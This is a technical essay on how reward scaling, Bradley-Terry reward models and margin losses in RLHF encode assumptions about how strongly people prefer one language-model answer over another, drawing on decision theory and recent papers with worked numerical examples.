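# How reward scaling choices encode assumptions about the strength of human preferences

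## What a reward score can say about the strength of a preference

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their output. People compare answers, and developers turn the comparisons into numerical rewards and train a language model to give answers that score well. Developers often stretch the rewards, cut them off at a limit or put them on a standard scale, mostly to keep training stable. Sometimes these steps are purely technical. But the size of a reward determines how strongly training favors one improvement over a competing one, so a change of scale can introduce an assumption about preference strength, which is how much more a person wants one output than another, rather than just which one they want.

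### How judgments become rewards

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method, RLHF, into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. They collect human preference data and use it to train a reward model, a network that gives a single number to a response to a prompt. Then they optimize the language model by reinforcement learning. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. After a model's initial training on text, developers now combine RLHF with training on example answers and on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Lambert describes RLHF as the part that deals with style and with preferences too subtle to write down as a rule.

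Much of the information about the strength of a preference is lost before any rescaling starts. Some labeling interfaces ask how much better the preferred answer is, and the raters for early versions of Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale. But Lambert reports in *Lecture 8*, part of a course based on the book, that almost everyone then reduces each label to "chosen" and "rejected". The reward model therefore has to estimate strength from data that record only which answer was preferred. It usually does this with the Bradley-Terry model, which infers strength from how often people pick one answer over another.

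After that the developers may rescale the scores, and then they train the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. For a prompt x, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π0)

where y is a response drawn from π, r is its reward, and π0 is the policy that training started from. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved away from π0, and β sets the price of moving. This KL penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only near the kind of text it was trained on.

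### Why the order of the answers is not enough

Economists distinguish ordinal utility, where the numbers give only the order of the options, from cardinal utility, where the sizes of the differences are also meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives an example of why ordinal utilities shouldn't be averaged. One pair of options has utilities 2 and 4, and another has 0 and 5. An even chance at either option in a pair has an average utility of 3 for the first pair and 2.5 for the second. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the order of all four options unchanged, but it raises the second pair's average to 5, above the first pair's.

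Policy training maximizes an average of this kind, taken over prompts and the responses the policy might give. RLHF therefore treats rewards as cardinal, even when no one collected cardinal data.

The classic way to assign cardinal numbers to a person's preferences is to offer them gambles. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. We offer them a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until they are indifferent between the lottery and a guaranteed holiday in Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok's score is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Bangkok gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, and 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5. Each number on the second scale is four times its counterpart on the first, plus one.

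John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern turned this procedure into a theorem in 1944. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, states it with three axioms about a person's preferences over gambles:

- The person can put all gambles in a consistent order, with ties allowed.
- Someone who prefers gamble p to gamble q also prefers a mixture of p with any other gamble to the same mixture of q with that gamble (independence).
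- If p is better than q and q is better than r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some other mixture of them is worse (continuity). This rules out outcomes that are infinitely good or bad.

The axioms hold if and only if there is a utility function u such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. This function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that a·u + b works equally well for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the person's choices determine the ratio of any two differences in utility. They don't determine how the strength of one person's preferences compares with another's. As the Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out, two travelers with identical utilities for the three cities may still care about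 the trip to very different degrees.

Lambert's lecture argues that RLHF relies on this theorem to justify using a single scalar reward, even though essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold for human raters. Raters' preferences drift during and after labeling, depend on framing, and have many dimensions. They can also be cyclic when the options are complex, so that a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. These problems are a good reason to distrust any particular set of rewards, but the scale of the rewards still matters because training acts on their ratios wherever they came from.

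### Does utility from gambles measure strength?

The axioms involve only which of two gambles a person prefers, not how strongly they prefer it. Fishburn quotes the economist William Baumol's description of the result as "the cardinal utility which is ordinal".

An older tradition, going back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, took utility to be how much a person values an outcome in itself, without reference to gambles. Fishburn shows how the two traditions would find the amount of money halfway in value between $0 and $100. A follower of Bernoulli asks what amount would make the increase from $0 matter as much as the remaining increase to $100. Von Neumann and Morgenstern would ask what sure amount is as good as a coin flip between $0 and $100. A person could answer $40 to one question and $30 to the other without contradiction. Either procedure, when completed, gives a cardinal scale, meaning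 one that is unique up to a positive affine transformation, so cardinality alone does not determine which scale measures the strength of a preference.

*Relative Risk Aversion* (Dyer and Sarin, 1981) illustrates the difference with oranges. Suppose someone is indifferent between three oranges for certain and an even chance of eight or none. The gamble averages four oranges, so by the standard definition this person is risk averse. But if getting the first three oranges matters to them exactly as much as getting five more after that, then three oranges lie halfway in value between none and eight, and the indifference comes entirely from the falling value of further oranges. Dyer and Sarin would call this person "relatively risk neutral". They count a person as relatively risk averse where u, the utility function that gambles reveal, bends downward more sharply than v, a function that measures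 strength of preference directly.

Choices between gambles can also exaggerate differences in the strength of preferences. In one of their cases, a person judges gambles only by the average number of units, even though each further unit matters less to them (v is the square root of the amount). For that person, u is the square of v. If the same held for answers to prompts, with bad answers at zero, improvements with strengths of 10 and 1 would get values of 100 and 1 from choices between gambles.

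Economists argued for decades over whether u and v are the same. John Harsanyi held that preferences over lotteries should depend only on how strongly a person feels about the outcomes, which would make u and v the same. Daniel Ellsberg separated the two notions in a 1954 article, and Dyer and Sarin list him and Fishburn among those who reject equating them, because the axioms for strength don't involve risk. Wakker (1994), in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, reports that in the 1950s Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility without risk meaningless, and Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's textbook listed the strength reading of risky utility as a fallacy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had themselves written in a footnote that they spoke of utility differences only to make the discussion easier.

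Wakker would still like a single notion of utility that has meaning without reference to gambles, with a separate account of how people distort probabilities. Wakker also explains why Dyer and Sarin's approach of keeping two functions, u and v, lost favor. Experiments suggested that much of the apparent gap between them could come from unstable preferences, measurement error, differences in how the questions were asked, and distorted probabilities. The approach also inherits the known failures of expected utility theory, and it is doubtful that anyone can observe v.

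In RLHF, a policy is a lottery over responses, and training maximizes expected reward. The reward that would lead training to the policy a person most wants is therefore a utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) formalize this in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* by treating prompts as the uncertain states of the world in decision theory. If someone's preferences over whole language models satisfy the axioms, the value of a model is a sum of its expected rewards over prompts.

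Whether such a reward also measures strength depends on a further condition, which Sarin worked out in *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice*. The size of a difference in one state must not depend on what would happen in the other states. For prompts, this means that how much better the good medical answer is must not depend on how well the model writes poems. That seems reasonable for unrelated prompts, but less so where a user's trust in one answer depends on the quality of the others.

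### Four ways to ask how much

People who talk about the strength of a preference may have any of four measurements in mind, and the measurements need not agree.

For a chatbot, measuring the trade-offs under risk just described would mean asking what chance of a dangerous answer a person would accept for the chance of an excellent one, when they could have a mediocre answer for certain. Hardly anyone collects such data from raters, although the theory calls for it.

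People can also judge differences directly. In an example retold in the Mises Institute's *III. Utility Theory*, the economist Lionel Robbins could say that he preferred a Rembrandt to a Holbein far less strongly than he preferred a Holbein to a Munnings. Raters make the same kind of judgment when they use labels such as "much better" and "slightly better". Dyer and Sarin worry that no choice a person makes can confirm such a report. Whitfill and Slocum add that the points of a rating scale have no fixed spacing, so a score of 1 out of 5 does not mean a fifth as good as 5 out of 5.

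One measure of preference strength is willingness to pay, the amount of money a person says an improvement is worth. Money has evenly spaced units, and a larger amount counts as a stronger preference. Dyer and Sarin object that this measure brings in a second good, money, and that it works only if the value of a given sum does not depend on which outcome the person has, and the value of an outcome does not depend on how much money they have. Whitfill and Slocum, who propose using willingness to pay in RLHF, explicitly make a similar assumption, that a dollar adds the same utility whatever the answers are.

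Preference strength can also mean how often people choose one answer over the other, or how confident they are. Comparison data provide this measure with little extra work, but it is the one least tied to importance. Whitfill and Slocum imagine two pairs of answers. In one pair, the answers are identical except that one has an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Nearly everyone picks the better answer in both cases, so the choice frequencies are about the same even though the health choice matters more. Choice frequency tracks how easy it is to see which answer is better. This can go along with how much the difference matters, for instance when small differences are also hard to notice, but it doesn't have to.

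### What training does with a reward gap

The objective with the KL penalty has an exact solution, and it shows which changes to a reward matter. Take a single prompt and define a policy

π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β·log Z. Put this expression for r into the objective, and it becomes −β·KL(π ‖ π*) + β·log Z. The last term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is π* itself.

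For any two responses, training therefore changes the log-odds of the first against the second by the reward gap (the difference between their rewards) divided by β. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first response when only those two are possible.

Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the problem of strength with two models. One removes a hazardous error from a medical answer. The other wins on two prompts out of three, but only through spelling and style. A person who could state values would give the medical fix 100 and the stylistic ones 0.2 each. In a milder version that is easier to calculate with, the good answer is worth 10 more than the bad one on a medical prompt and 1 more on a style prompt. If the starting policy gives each answer an even chance and β is 5, the log-odds of the better answer rise by 2 on the medical prompt and by 0.2 on the style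 prompt, which preserves the 10 to 1 ratio between the two improvements. The better answer's probability becomes 0.88 on the medical prompt and 0.55 on the style prompt.

Here is what happens to it under a few changes to the reward, with the bad answer at 0 on both prompts and β still at 5:

| Change to the reward | Medical gap | Style gap | Ratio | Probability of the better answer, medical and style |
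| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.88 and 0.55 |
| Double every reward | 20 | 2 | 10 | 0.98 and 0.60 |
| Add 100 to both medical rewards | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.88 and 0.55 |
| Divide the medical rewards by 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 and 0.55 |
| Take the square root of every reward | 3.2 | 1 | 3.2 | 0.65 and 0.55 |

Adding a constant b(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x multiplies all the exponentials for that prompt by the same factor, which Z cancels. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant a has the same effect as dividing β by a, so doubling both the rewards and β leaves the probabilities unchanged. Replacing r with a·r + b(x) therefore only changes how far training moves the policy overall, and a developer can undo this by multiplying β by a. If the developer fixes the total KL divergence instead of β, even that effect disappears. Whitfill and Slocum note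 that a penalty amounts to a limit on how far the policy may move, and under a fixed limit β scales with the rewards.

Dividing by a different number on each prompt, however, introduces a factor a(x) that acts like a separate β for every prompt. In the table, this factor erases the difference between a medical error and a matter of taste, and no single β can restore it.

A curved transformation such as the square root also changes the ratio, by an amount that depends on where the zero was. Adding 100 to every reward before taking the square root makes the ratio 9.8 instead of 3.2. The choice of offset, which had no effect on the ratio before the transformation, therefore becomes an assumption about the strength of the preference.

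Whitfill and Slocum prove that two rewards rank all possible policies alike by expected reward if and only if one equals a·r + b(x), where r is the other reward, a is a single positive constant for all prompts, and b(x) is an offset for each prompt. This is stricter than applying von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to each prompt separately. Someone could answer any number of questions about gambles between medical answers, and about gambles between style answers, without fixing the size of one unit relative to the other. That requires choices that set one prompt against the other. A step in the pipeline therefore preserves the ranking of policies only if it multiplies all rewards by one positive factor and adds an offset for each prompt. If it does anything else, somebody should be able to say why the ratio of 10 to 1 ought to change.

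### When strength makes a difference

With no penalty and unlimited capacity, only the ranking of the answers to each of these two prompts would matter. Training would put all the probability on the best answer to each, whether the gaps were 10 and 1 or 1 and 10.

The strength of a preference matters when prompts share a limited amount of KL divergence from the starting policy. In the example above, the medical prompt accounts for 98.5% of the total KL divergence, and the two improvements together raise expected reward by 3.86. If a developer makes the two reward gaps equal and trains until the total KL divergence is the same, the better answer gets a probability of 0.78 on both prompts. Measured by the true values, the gain is then 3.08, a fifth less, because more of the KL divergence goes to improving style and less to improving the medical answer.

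Even without a KL limit, improving the policy on one prompt can make it worse on another, because all prompts share one set of network weights. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples through a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The overall loss fell, but on 27% of the prompts it ended higher than it began. They interpret this as training making trade-offs between prompts without data on how to make them. Some of the increases could also come from overfitting or noise, which this count cannot distinguish from trade-offs, but it is hard to believe that improvement on one prompt never hurts another.

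Strength also matters within a single prompt when the policy has to choose between a safe, middling answer and a gamble. Suppose the model can either name a specific dose or tell the user to ask a pharmacist. Naming a dose gets a reward of 10 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, while referring the user to a pharmacist gets 7. Ignoring the KL penalty, naming a dose has the higher expected reward only if the model is right more than 70% of the time. Dividing all three rewards by 10 doesn't change that threshold, even though the same factor would distort the competition between prompts. Taking square roots raises the threshold to 84%, so the model should refer more users to a pharmacist even though the order of the three outcomes is the same. A transformation that flattens high rewards builds in risk aversion, in the textbook sense, even if none of the raters is risk averse.

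## The Bradley-Terry model, which reads strength from how often people agree

Developers usually get reward gaps, such as 10 for the medical prompt and 1 for the style prompt, from the Bradley-Terry model. In this model, the more people agree on which response is better, the stronger the preference.

### The model and its loss

As Lambert presents it, every item has a hidden strength s greater than zero, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is

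P(A over B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

An item three times as strong as its rival wins three comparisons out of four. The reward is the logarithm of the strength, r = log s. Substituting exp(r) for s and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)) gives the form that RLHF uses:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The predicted choices depend only on the reward gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, proves that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves them unchanged. Comparisons therefore can't determine that amount, but this does no harm because it doesn't affect policy training either.

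The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. It scores both answers in each comparison, and its loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice. It is 0.69 when the two answers have equal rewards, falls to 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by 1, and rises to 1.31 when it trails by 1. Minimizing the average loss over the dataset yields the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. This is logistic regression on reward differences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that economists would call it a binary logit, their standard model of a choice between two options.

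The idea of measuring a difference by how often people misjudge it comes from psychology. In 1927 Louis Thurstone proposed that someone comparing two stimuli forms a noisy impression of each and picks the larger. He assumed the noise was normally distributed, so the share of judgments that favor the stronger stimulus depends on the difference between the average impressions, divided by the spread of the noise. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model for ranking items from paired comparisons in 1952. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived the same ratio of strengths from the axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available.

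*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) connects the formula to Thurstone's picture. A rater has a utility u for each answer, and a random error shifts it at the moment of choice. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale τ, their difference follows a logistic distribution, and

P(A over B) = σ((u(A) − u(B)) / τ)

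So the reward in the Bradley-Terry model corresponds to u/τ, the rater's utility divided by the size of the rater's errors.

### A reward gap is a log-odds

Solving the formula for the reward gap gives r(A) − r(B) = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who choose A. This is the log-odds of choosing A. The table compares some values with those that Thurstone's normal noise would imply.

| Share choosing the better answer | Reward gap | Gap relative to the 75% case | The same with normal noise |
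| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 6.3 | 4.6 |

The last two columns differ at high levels of agreement. A 99.9% preference is 6.3 or 4.6 times as strong as a 75% one, depending on the assumed shape of the noise, which developers choose for convenience. Repeated comparisons among three or more answers to the same prompt could test that assumption, but few RLHF datasets contain enough of them.

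A larger problem is that 99% agreement produces a reward gap of 4.6 whatever is at stake. Suppose that 99% of raters choose the better answer on the medical prompt, and 99% also choose it on the style prompt because the worse answer has a glaring typo. The true values are 10 and 1, but both reward gaps are 4.6. With β at 5, training raises the probability of the better answer to 0.71 on both prompts, instead of 0.88 on the medical prompt and 0.55 on the style prompt. With agreement on the medical prompt still at 99%, the reward gaps would have the correct 10 to 1 ratio only if 61% of raters chose the better answer on the style prompt.

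### Careful judges look like judges with strong preferences

Econometricians have long worked with this problem because they fit the same kind of model to choices between products or train routes. Bierlaire explains in *Derivation of the logit model* that the scale of the utilities appears multiplied by the coefficients that describe a person's tastes, so data can reveal only the product. Every option becomes equally likely as the errors grow without limit, and the best option is always chosen as they shrink to nothing. Bierlaire warns that the scale still exists even though the data cannot identify it separately, and that this matters when someone applies the model to a specific case.

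Suppose two raters both value one answer 1 unit of utility more than another. A careful rater with τ = 0.5 picks the better answer 88% of the time, and a hurried one with τ = 2 picks it 62% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted separately to each rater's choices gives reward gaps of 2 and 0.5, so the careful rater appears to care four times as much. A rater with τ = 1 who values the difference at 2 units would pick the better answer as often as the careful one.

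If τ is the same on every prompt, this ambiguity is harmless because a developer can compensate by changing β. But if raters make larger errors on some prompts than on others, the reward is u/τ(x), and dividing by a different τ on each prompt can change which policy scores best. In the example with 99% agreement on both prompts, τ is 2.2 on the medical prompt and 0.22 on the style prompt.

In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose argue that attempts to separate random differences in people's error scale from random differences in their tastes are misguided. Several published models had given each person a random error scale as well as random tastes, and had fitted the data better than models with random tastes alone. Hess and Rose show that these are different ways of writing the same model, and that the better fit comes from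 more flexible distributions. They are more sympathetic to work that ties the scale to something measurable about the person or the choice, as Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere did in 1993, if not others before them. But they caution that unexplained differences in taste can distort this as well. The equivalent for RLHF would be to record how long raters took or whether they knew the subject, which would still require assuming that the recorded variable affects errors and not preferences.

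In RLHF, raters compare only answers to the same prompt, so they never make the choices that would establish a common unit across prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a method for learning preference strength, notes that when comparisons stay within a domain such as code, the data provide no basis for comparing utilities across domains. Bradley-Terry rewards look comparable across prompts only because they are all measured in the same unit, the size of the raters' errors.

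### When frequencies do carry strength

There is still a reasonable case for the model. People do make more mistakes when two options are close in value, and *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) counts it as a feature of the model that it allows for this inconsistency. If errors become rarer as the reward gap grows, and τ stays constant across prompts, choice frequencies contain cardinal information even though each choice is ordinal. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a large literature showing that maximum likelihood recovers the model's true parameters when the data follow it. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves a similar result for reward models that work on numerical representations of text. With enough comparisons, the estimates converge to the true rewards, up to an additive constant.

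Reading strength from agreement is most plausible when the two answers are long and differ in many ways. One rater likes the headings, another dislikes the tone, and these tastes act as noise of roughly the same size on every pair. The noise often outweighs a small improvement in wording but seldom outweighs a dangerous error. In such data, how often an improvement wins is some evidence of how much it matters.

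The typo example breaks the argument because the two answers are otherwise identical. A rater's opinion of the headings applies to both answers and cancels out, so almost no noise remains and even a trivial difference decides the choice. The model assumes the errors on the two answers are independent, which is a poor assumption for near-copies. The argument also fails when the important difference is hard to see. If 99% of raters notice a typo but only 90% know enough medicine to notice a dangerous dose, the reward gaps are 4.6 and 2.2, so the typo appears to matter about twice as much.

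*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends treating the model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, and Lambert calls it a useful approximation that often works well. Such an approximation can identify the better answer without measuring how strongly people prefer it. Whitfill and Slocum compared the model's reward gaps with what raters said they would pay and found a poor match. Pooling several raters adds another ambiguity. If 75% of them choose one answer, they may all be unsure, or a quarter may firmly prefer the other.

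### Most pairs get only one label

So far we have assumed that the share of raters who prefer A is known. Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets typically contain only one comparison per pair of answers. The observed share is then always 100%, and the loss for that pair alone is lowest at an infinite reward gap. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) likewise notes that the standard loss gives every chosen answer a target win probability of 1, which no finite reward gap can produce, even when the rater barely preferred that answer.

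The reward gap stays finite because the network generalizes. It cannot give every pair its own reward, so it learns features that many pairs share, and raters do not always choose the response with a given feature. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs that differ only in whether the spelling is correct, and raters chose the correct spelling in 990 of them. A network that can represent spelling only as one feature will learn a reward gap of 4.6 for it, even if no two raters saw the same pair. The frequency in the Bradley-Terry formula is now taken across different pairs that the network represents in the same way.

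The strength of a preference therefore depends on which pairs the network treats as alike. If it does not distinguish a harmless factual slip from a lethal one, it gives both the same reward gap, based on their average. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that inference from preference data is underdetermined outside the data's coverage, and a policy in training can easily produce answers unlike any that raters compared.

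Now suppose raters chose the correct spelling in all 1,000 pairs. Raising the reward for correct spelling always lowers the loss, so there is no best value. The same happens to a whole dataset if some setting of the final layer ranks every pair correctly, which is fairly easy for a large network. Doubling the weights in that layer doubles every reward gap and reduces the loss on every pair. The size of the rewards then depends on when training stops, how large its steps are, and whether the loss contains a penalty for large weights. The ratios between the gaps depend on the network's features and the details of training, because there are no mixed choices to constrain them. Lambert reports that developers most commonly make only one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. This also limits how far the gaps can grow, although developers don't choose the number of passes to estimate how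 much people care.

### Small errors near certainty

Even with several ratings per pair, strong preferences are the hardest to measure. Raising agreement from 75% to 76% increases the reward gap by 0.05, while raising it from 99% to 99.9%, a slightly smaller step, increases the gap by 2.3. A hundred ratings of one pair would contain one dissenting vote on average at 99% agreement and usually none at 99.9%, so they could hardly distinguish a gap of 4.6 from one of 6.9. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* concludes from its error bound that raters should compare answers that are relatively close in reward. This is statistically sensible, but it means inferring a large difference, such as the one between a safe answer and a dangerous one, from a chain of smaller ones.

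Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, studied how errors spread through such chains. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds gap between A and B is the gap between A and C plus the gap between C and B. In their example, 99% of the training data favor A over C, and 2% favor C over B. The two gaps are 4.6 and −3.9, so the model should predict that 67% prefer A to B.

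The paper then compares two hypothetical trained models that each miss the 99% figure by about one percentage point, with one learning 99.99% and the other 98.01%. By the paper's formula, the first predicts that 99.5% of people prefer A to B (the paper prints 96%, apparently an arithmetic error), and the second predicts 50%. Two models that look almost the same on the training data thus make very different predictions about a comparison that nobody made. Their probabilities for A over C are close, but their reward gaps between A and C are 9.2 and 3.9, and policy training uses the gaps.

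Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this result extends beyond the logistic curve to any smooth, symmetric model based on score differences. When preferences come close to certainty, such a model can amplify a change in one probability by an arbitrarily large factor. For the Bradley-Terry model, they also calculate how common amplification is. If all values of the two known probabilities are equally likely, their formula gives amplification by a factor of more than 2 in about 7% of cases and more than 10 in about 0.3%. Those figures could understate the problem in a dataset where most preferences are lopsided.

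To test the effect in a language model, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In every run, 99% of the examples comparing the first animal with the second favored the first. The share favoring the second over the third varied between runs from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, and no example compared the first with the third. After each run they asked the model for its preference 200 times. A comparatively small change in the data sometimes moved the model from almost never choosing an animal to almost always choosing it. Some of these large swings fell outside the regions where the theory predicts them, so the experiment supports the general worry more than the exact formula. The researchers attributed the unpredicted swings to the model's existing biases and to difficulties in optimization.

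They see a trade-off for developers, who can either represent dominant preferences faithfully and accept less robust predictions, or weaken those preferences to make predictions more robust. They suggest the first option may suit a model used only to suppress unsafe behavior in a limited domain. Having raters rank three or more answers at once also reduces the sensitivity, but labeling costs more.

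### How different the answers look to the network

The way the network learns brings in another influence on the reward gap, which has nothing to do with raters. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, worked out how strongly each comparison changes a reward model during training. Let d be the current reward gap between the chosen and the rejected answer, and let D be the distance between the network's internal representations of the two answers just before the final scoring layer. For that layer, the size of the update is exactly

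(1 − σ(d)) · D

The first factor in the size of an update is the prediction error, which is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and so needs a larger correction. The second factor, the distance between the two responses' representations, has no such justification. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive an upper limit of the same form, assuming that the representations change smoothly with the weights. Among pairs with nearly equal prediction errors, they found that updates still grew with distance.

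The network represents a refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful request very differently, so D is large. It represents a correct program and a copy with one wrong variable almost identically, so that pair produces a weak update even if the model ranks the two in the wrong order. The same would apply to two medical answers that differ by one digit in the dose.

Distance affects the reward gap more strongly than the formula suggests. In the scoring layer, one small training step on a pair raises that pair's gap in proportion to (1 − σ(d)) · D², because the distance affects both the size of the update and how much the update changes the two scores. If two pairs have the same d but one is twice as far apart, its gap grows four times as much.

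Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the average distance in recent batches divided by the pair's own distance. They tested it on two small language models, each trained on two datasets of 80,000 comparisons. RewardBench, a benchmark that checks how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, gave these accuracies in percent:

| Language model and training data | Reasoning, standard loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Average, standard loss | Average, NormBT |
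| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 | 80.3 | 81.5 |

The gains are concentrated in reasoning, where the paired answers are most alike. Scores in other categories changed little, and some fell. For example, the Llama model trained on Skywork lost 2.2 points on chat and 1.1 on safety. The improvement in reasoning is probably real, because a repeat with five random seeds and half of the Unified-Feedback data gave an average gain of 5.2 points, with a stated uncertainty of 2.1.

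These results show that NormBT helps a reward model find the better answer, but not that its reward gaps have the right sizes, because RewardBench tests only the order within each pair. Xie and colleagues also had the reward models pick the best of up to 402 answers to a prompt. A larger reward model rated NormBT's picks higher, but picking the top answer also depends only on order. A developer could multiply all the rewards on one prompt by 100 without changing either result.

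NormBT also makes an assumption about strength. It gives every pair with the same prediction error about the same size of update in the scoring layer, whether the worse answer contains a typo or recommends a lethal dose. A step in that layer still raises the reward gap in proportion to D, so pairs with more distinct representations keep part of their advantage. Some answers have similar representations because they are about equally good, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or near-duplicate pairs may need extra handling. Their own data contained few such pairs because they had filtered out those with identical ratings.

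## The margin in the Llama 2 reward model

The standard Bradley-Terry loss uses only the rater's choice and ignores how much better the rater said the chosen answer was. Meta included these ratings in the loss for its Llama 2 reward models. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company collected more than a million comparisons for its chat models. An annotator wrote a prompt, saw two answers from different versions of the model, and had to choose one. The annotator then marked the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure.

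Meta converted each mark into a number m, the margin, and subtracted it from the reward gap:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m)

Meta tried two ways of converting the four grades into margins. From the strongest grade to the weakest, the large margin was 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the small margin was 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. With the large margin, an answer that the annotator called significantly better must score 3 points higher than the other answer to bring the loss down to 0.69, which is the loss for a tie without a margin.

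### What the margin assumes

Both versions space the grades evenly, so the step from "slightly better" to "better" adds as much margin as the step from "better" to "significantly better". A grade also adds the same margin on every prompt, whether the annotator was comparing drug doses or limericks. Because reward gaps are log-odds, the margin also sets how many log-odds each grade adds. A margin of 3 equals the gap implied by 95% agreement, and a margin of 1 equals the gap implied by 73% agreement. Meta's two versions differ only in this scale, so comparing them could not test whether the grades are evenly spaced or whether a grade means the same thing on every prompt.

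The meaning of a grade may have changed even within the project. Over 14 weekly batches, the share of near-ties rose sharply and the share of strong preferences fell. Touvron and colleagues say this happened because the chat model improved, which left annotators choosing between two good answers. But if annotators also graded relative to the pairs they had seen recently, "significantly better" meant a smaller difference in the last batch than in the first.

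In the running example, where the true gaps are 10 and 1, suppose raters call the good medical answer significantly better and the good style answer slightly better. The large margin then requires score leads of 3 and 1, so a 10-to-1 difference in strength becomes 3-to-1. The small margin gives the same ratio. This is the largest ratio the grades allow, unless raters call the style difference negligible, which sets its margin to 0 and makes the ratio infinite.

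### How far the margin moves the reward gap

The gap that training produces also depends on how many people agree. Suppose a share p of judges prefer A, the rest prefer B, and every judge marks the same strength m. If g is the reward gap between A and B, the average loss is

−p·log σ(g − m) − (1 − p)·log σ(−g − m)

It is lowest where its derivative with respect to g is zero, which happens when

p·σ(m − g) = (1 − p)·σ(m + g)

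With m = 0 the solution is the ordinary log-odds. With a margin it is larger:

| Share preferring A | Best gap, m = 0 | Best gap, m = 1 | Best gap, m = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 5.6 | 7.6 |

When nearly all raters agree, the reward gap is the log-odds of their choice plus the margin. It therefore combines two different measures of preference strength, how often raters chose an answer and how strongly they said they preferred it. If 99% of raters choose the better answer on both the medical prompt and the style prompt, margins of 3 and 1 give gaps of 7.6 and 5.6. Their ratio is 1.4, which is better than the plain Bradley-Terry model's ratio of 1 but far below the true ratio of 10. With β at 5, policy training gives the better answers probabilities of 0.82 and 0.75, where the true values would give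 0.88 and 0.55.

A margin also gives strong preferences only a little more weight than weak ones. Each comparison pushes the reward gap with strength σ(m − d), where m is the margin and d is the chosen answer's current lead in reward. At a tie, this strength is 0.5 for a margin of 0 and 0.95 for a margin of 3, so the strongest grade counts less than twice as much as the weakest. Suppose 75% of judges barely prefer A and mark it 0, while 25% find B significantly better and mark it 3. Adding up the marks would favor B, but training with the margin loss puts A ahead by 0.7.

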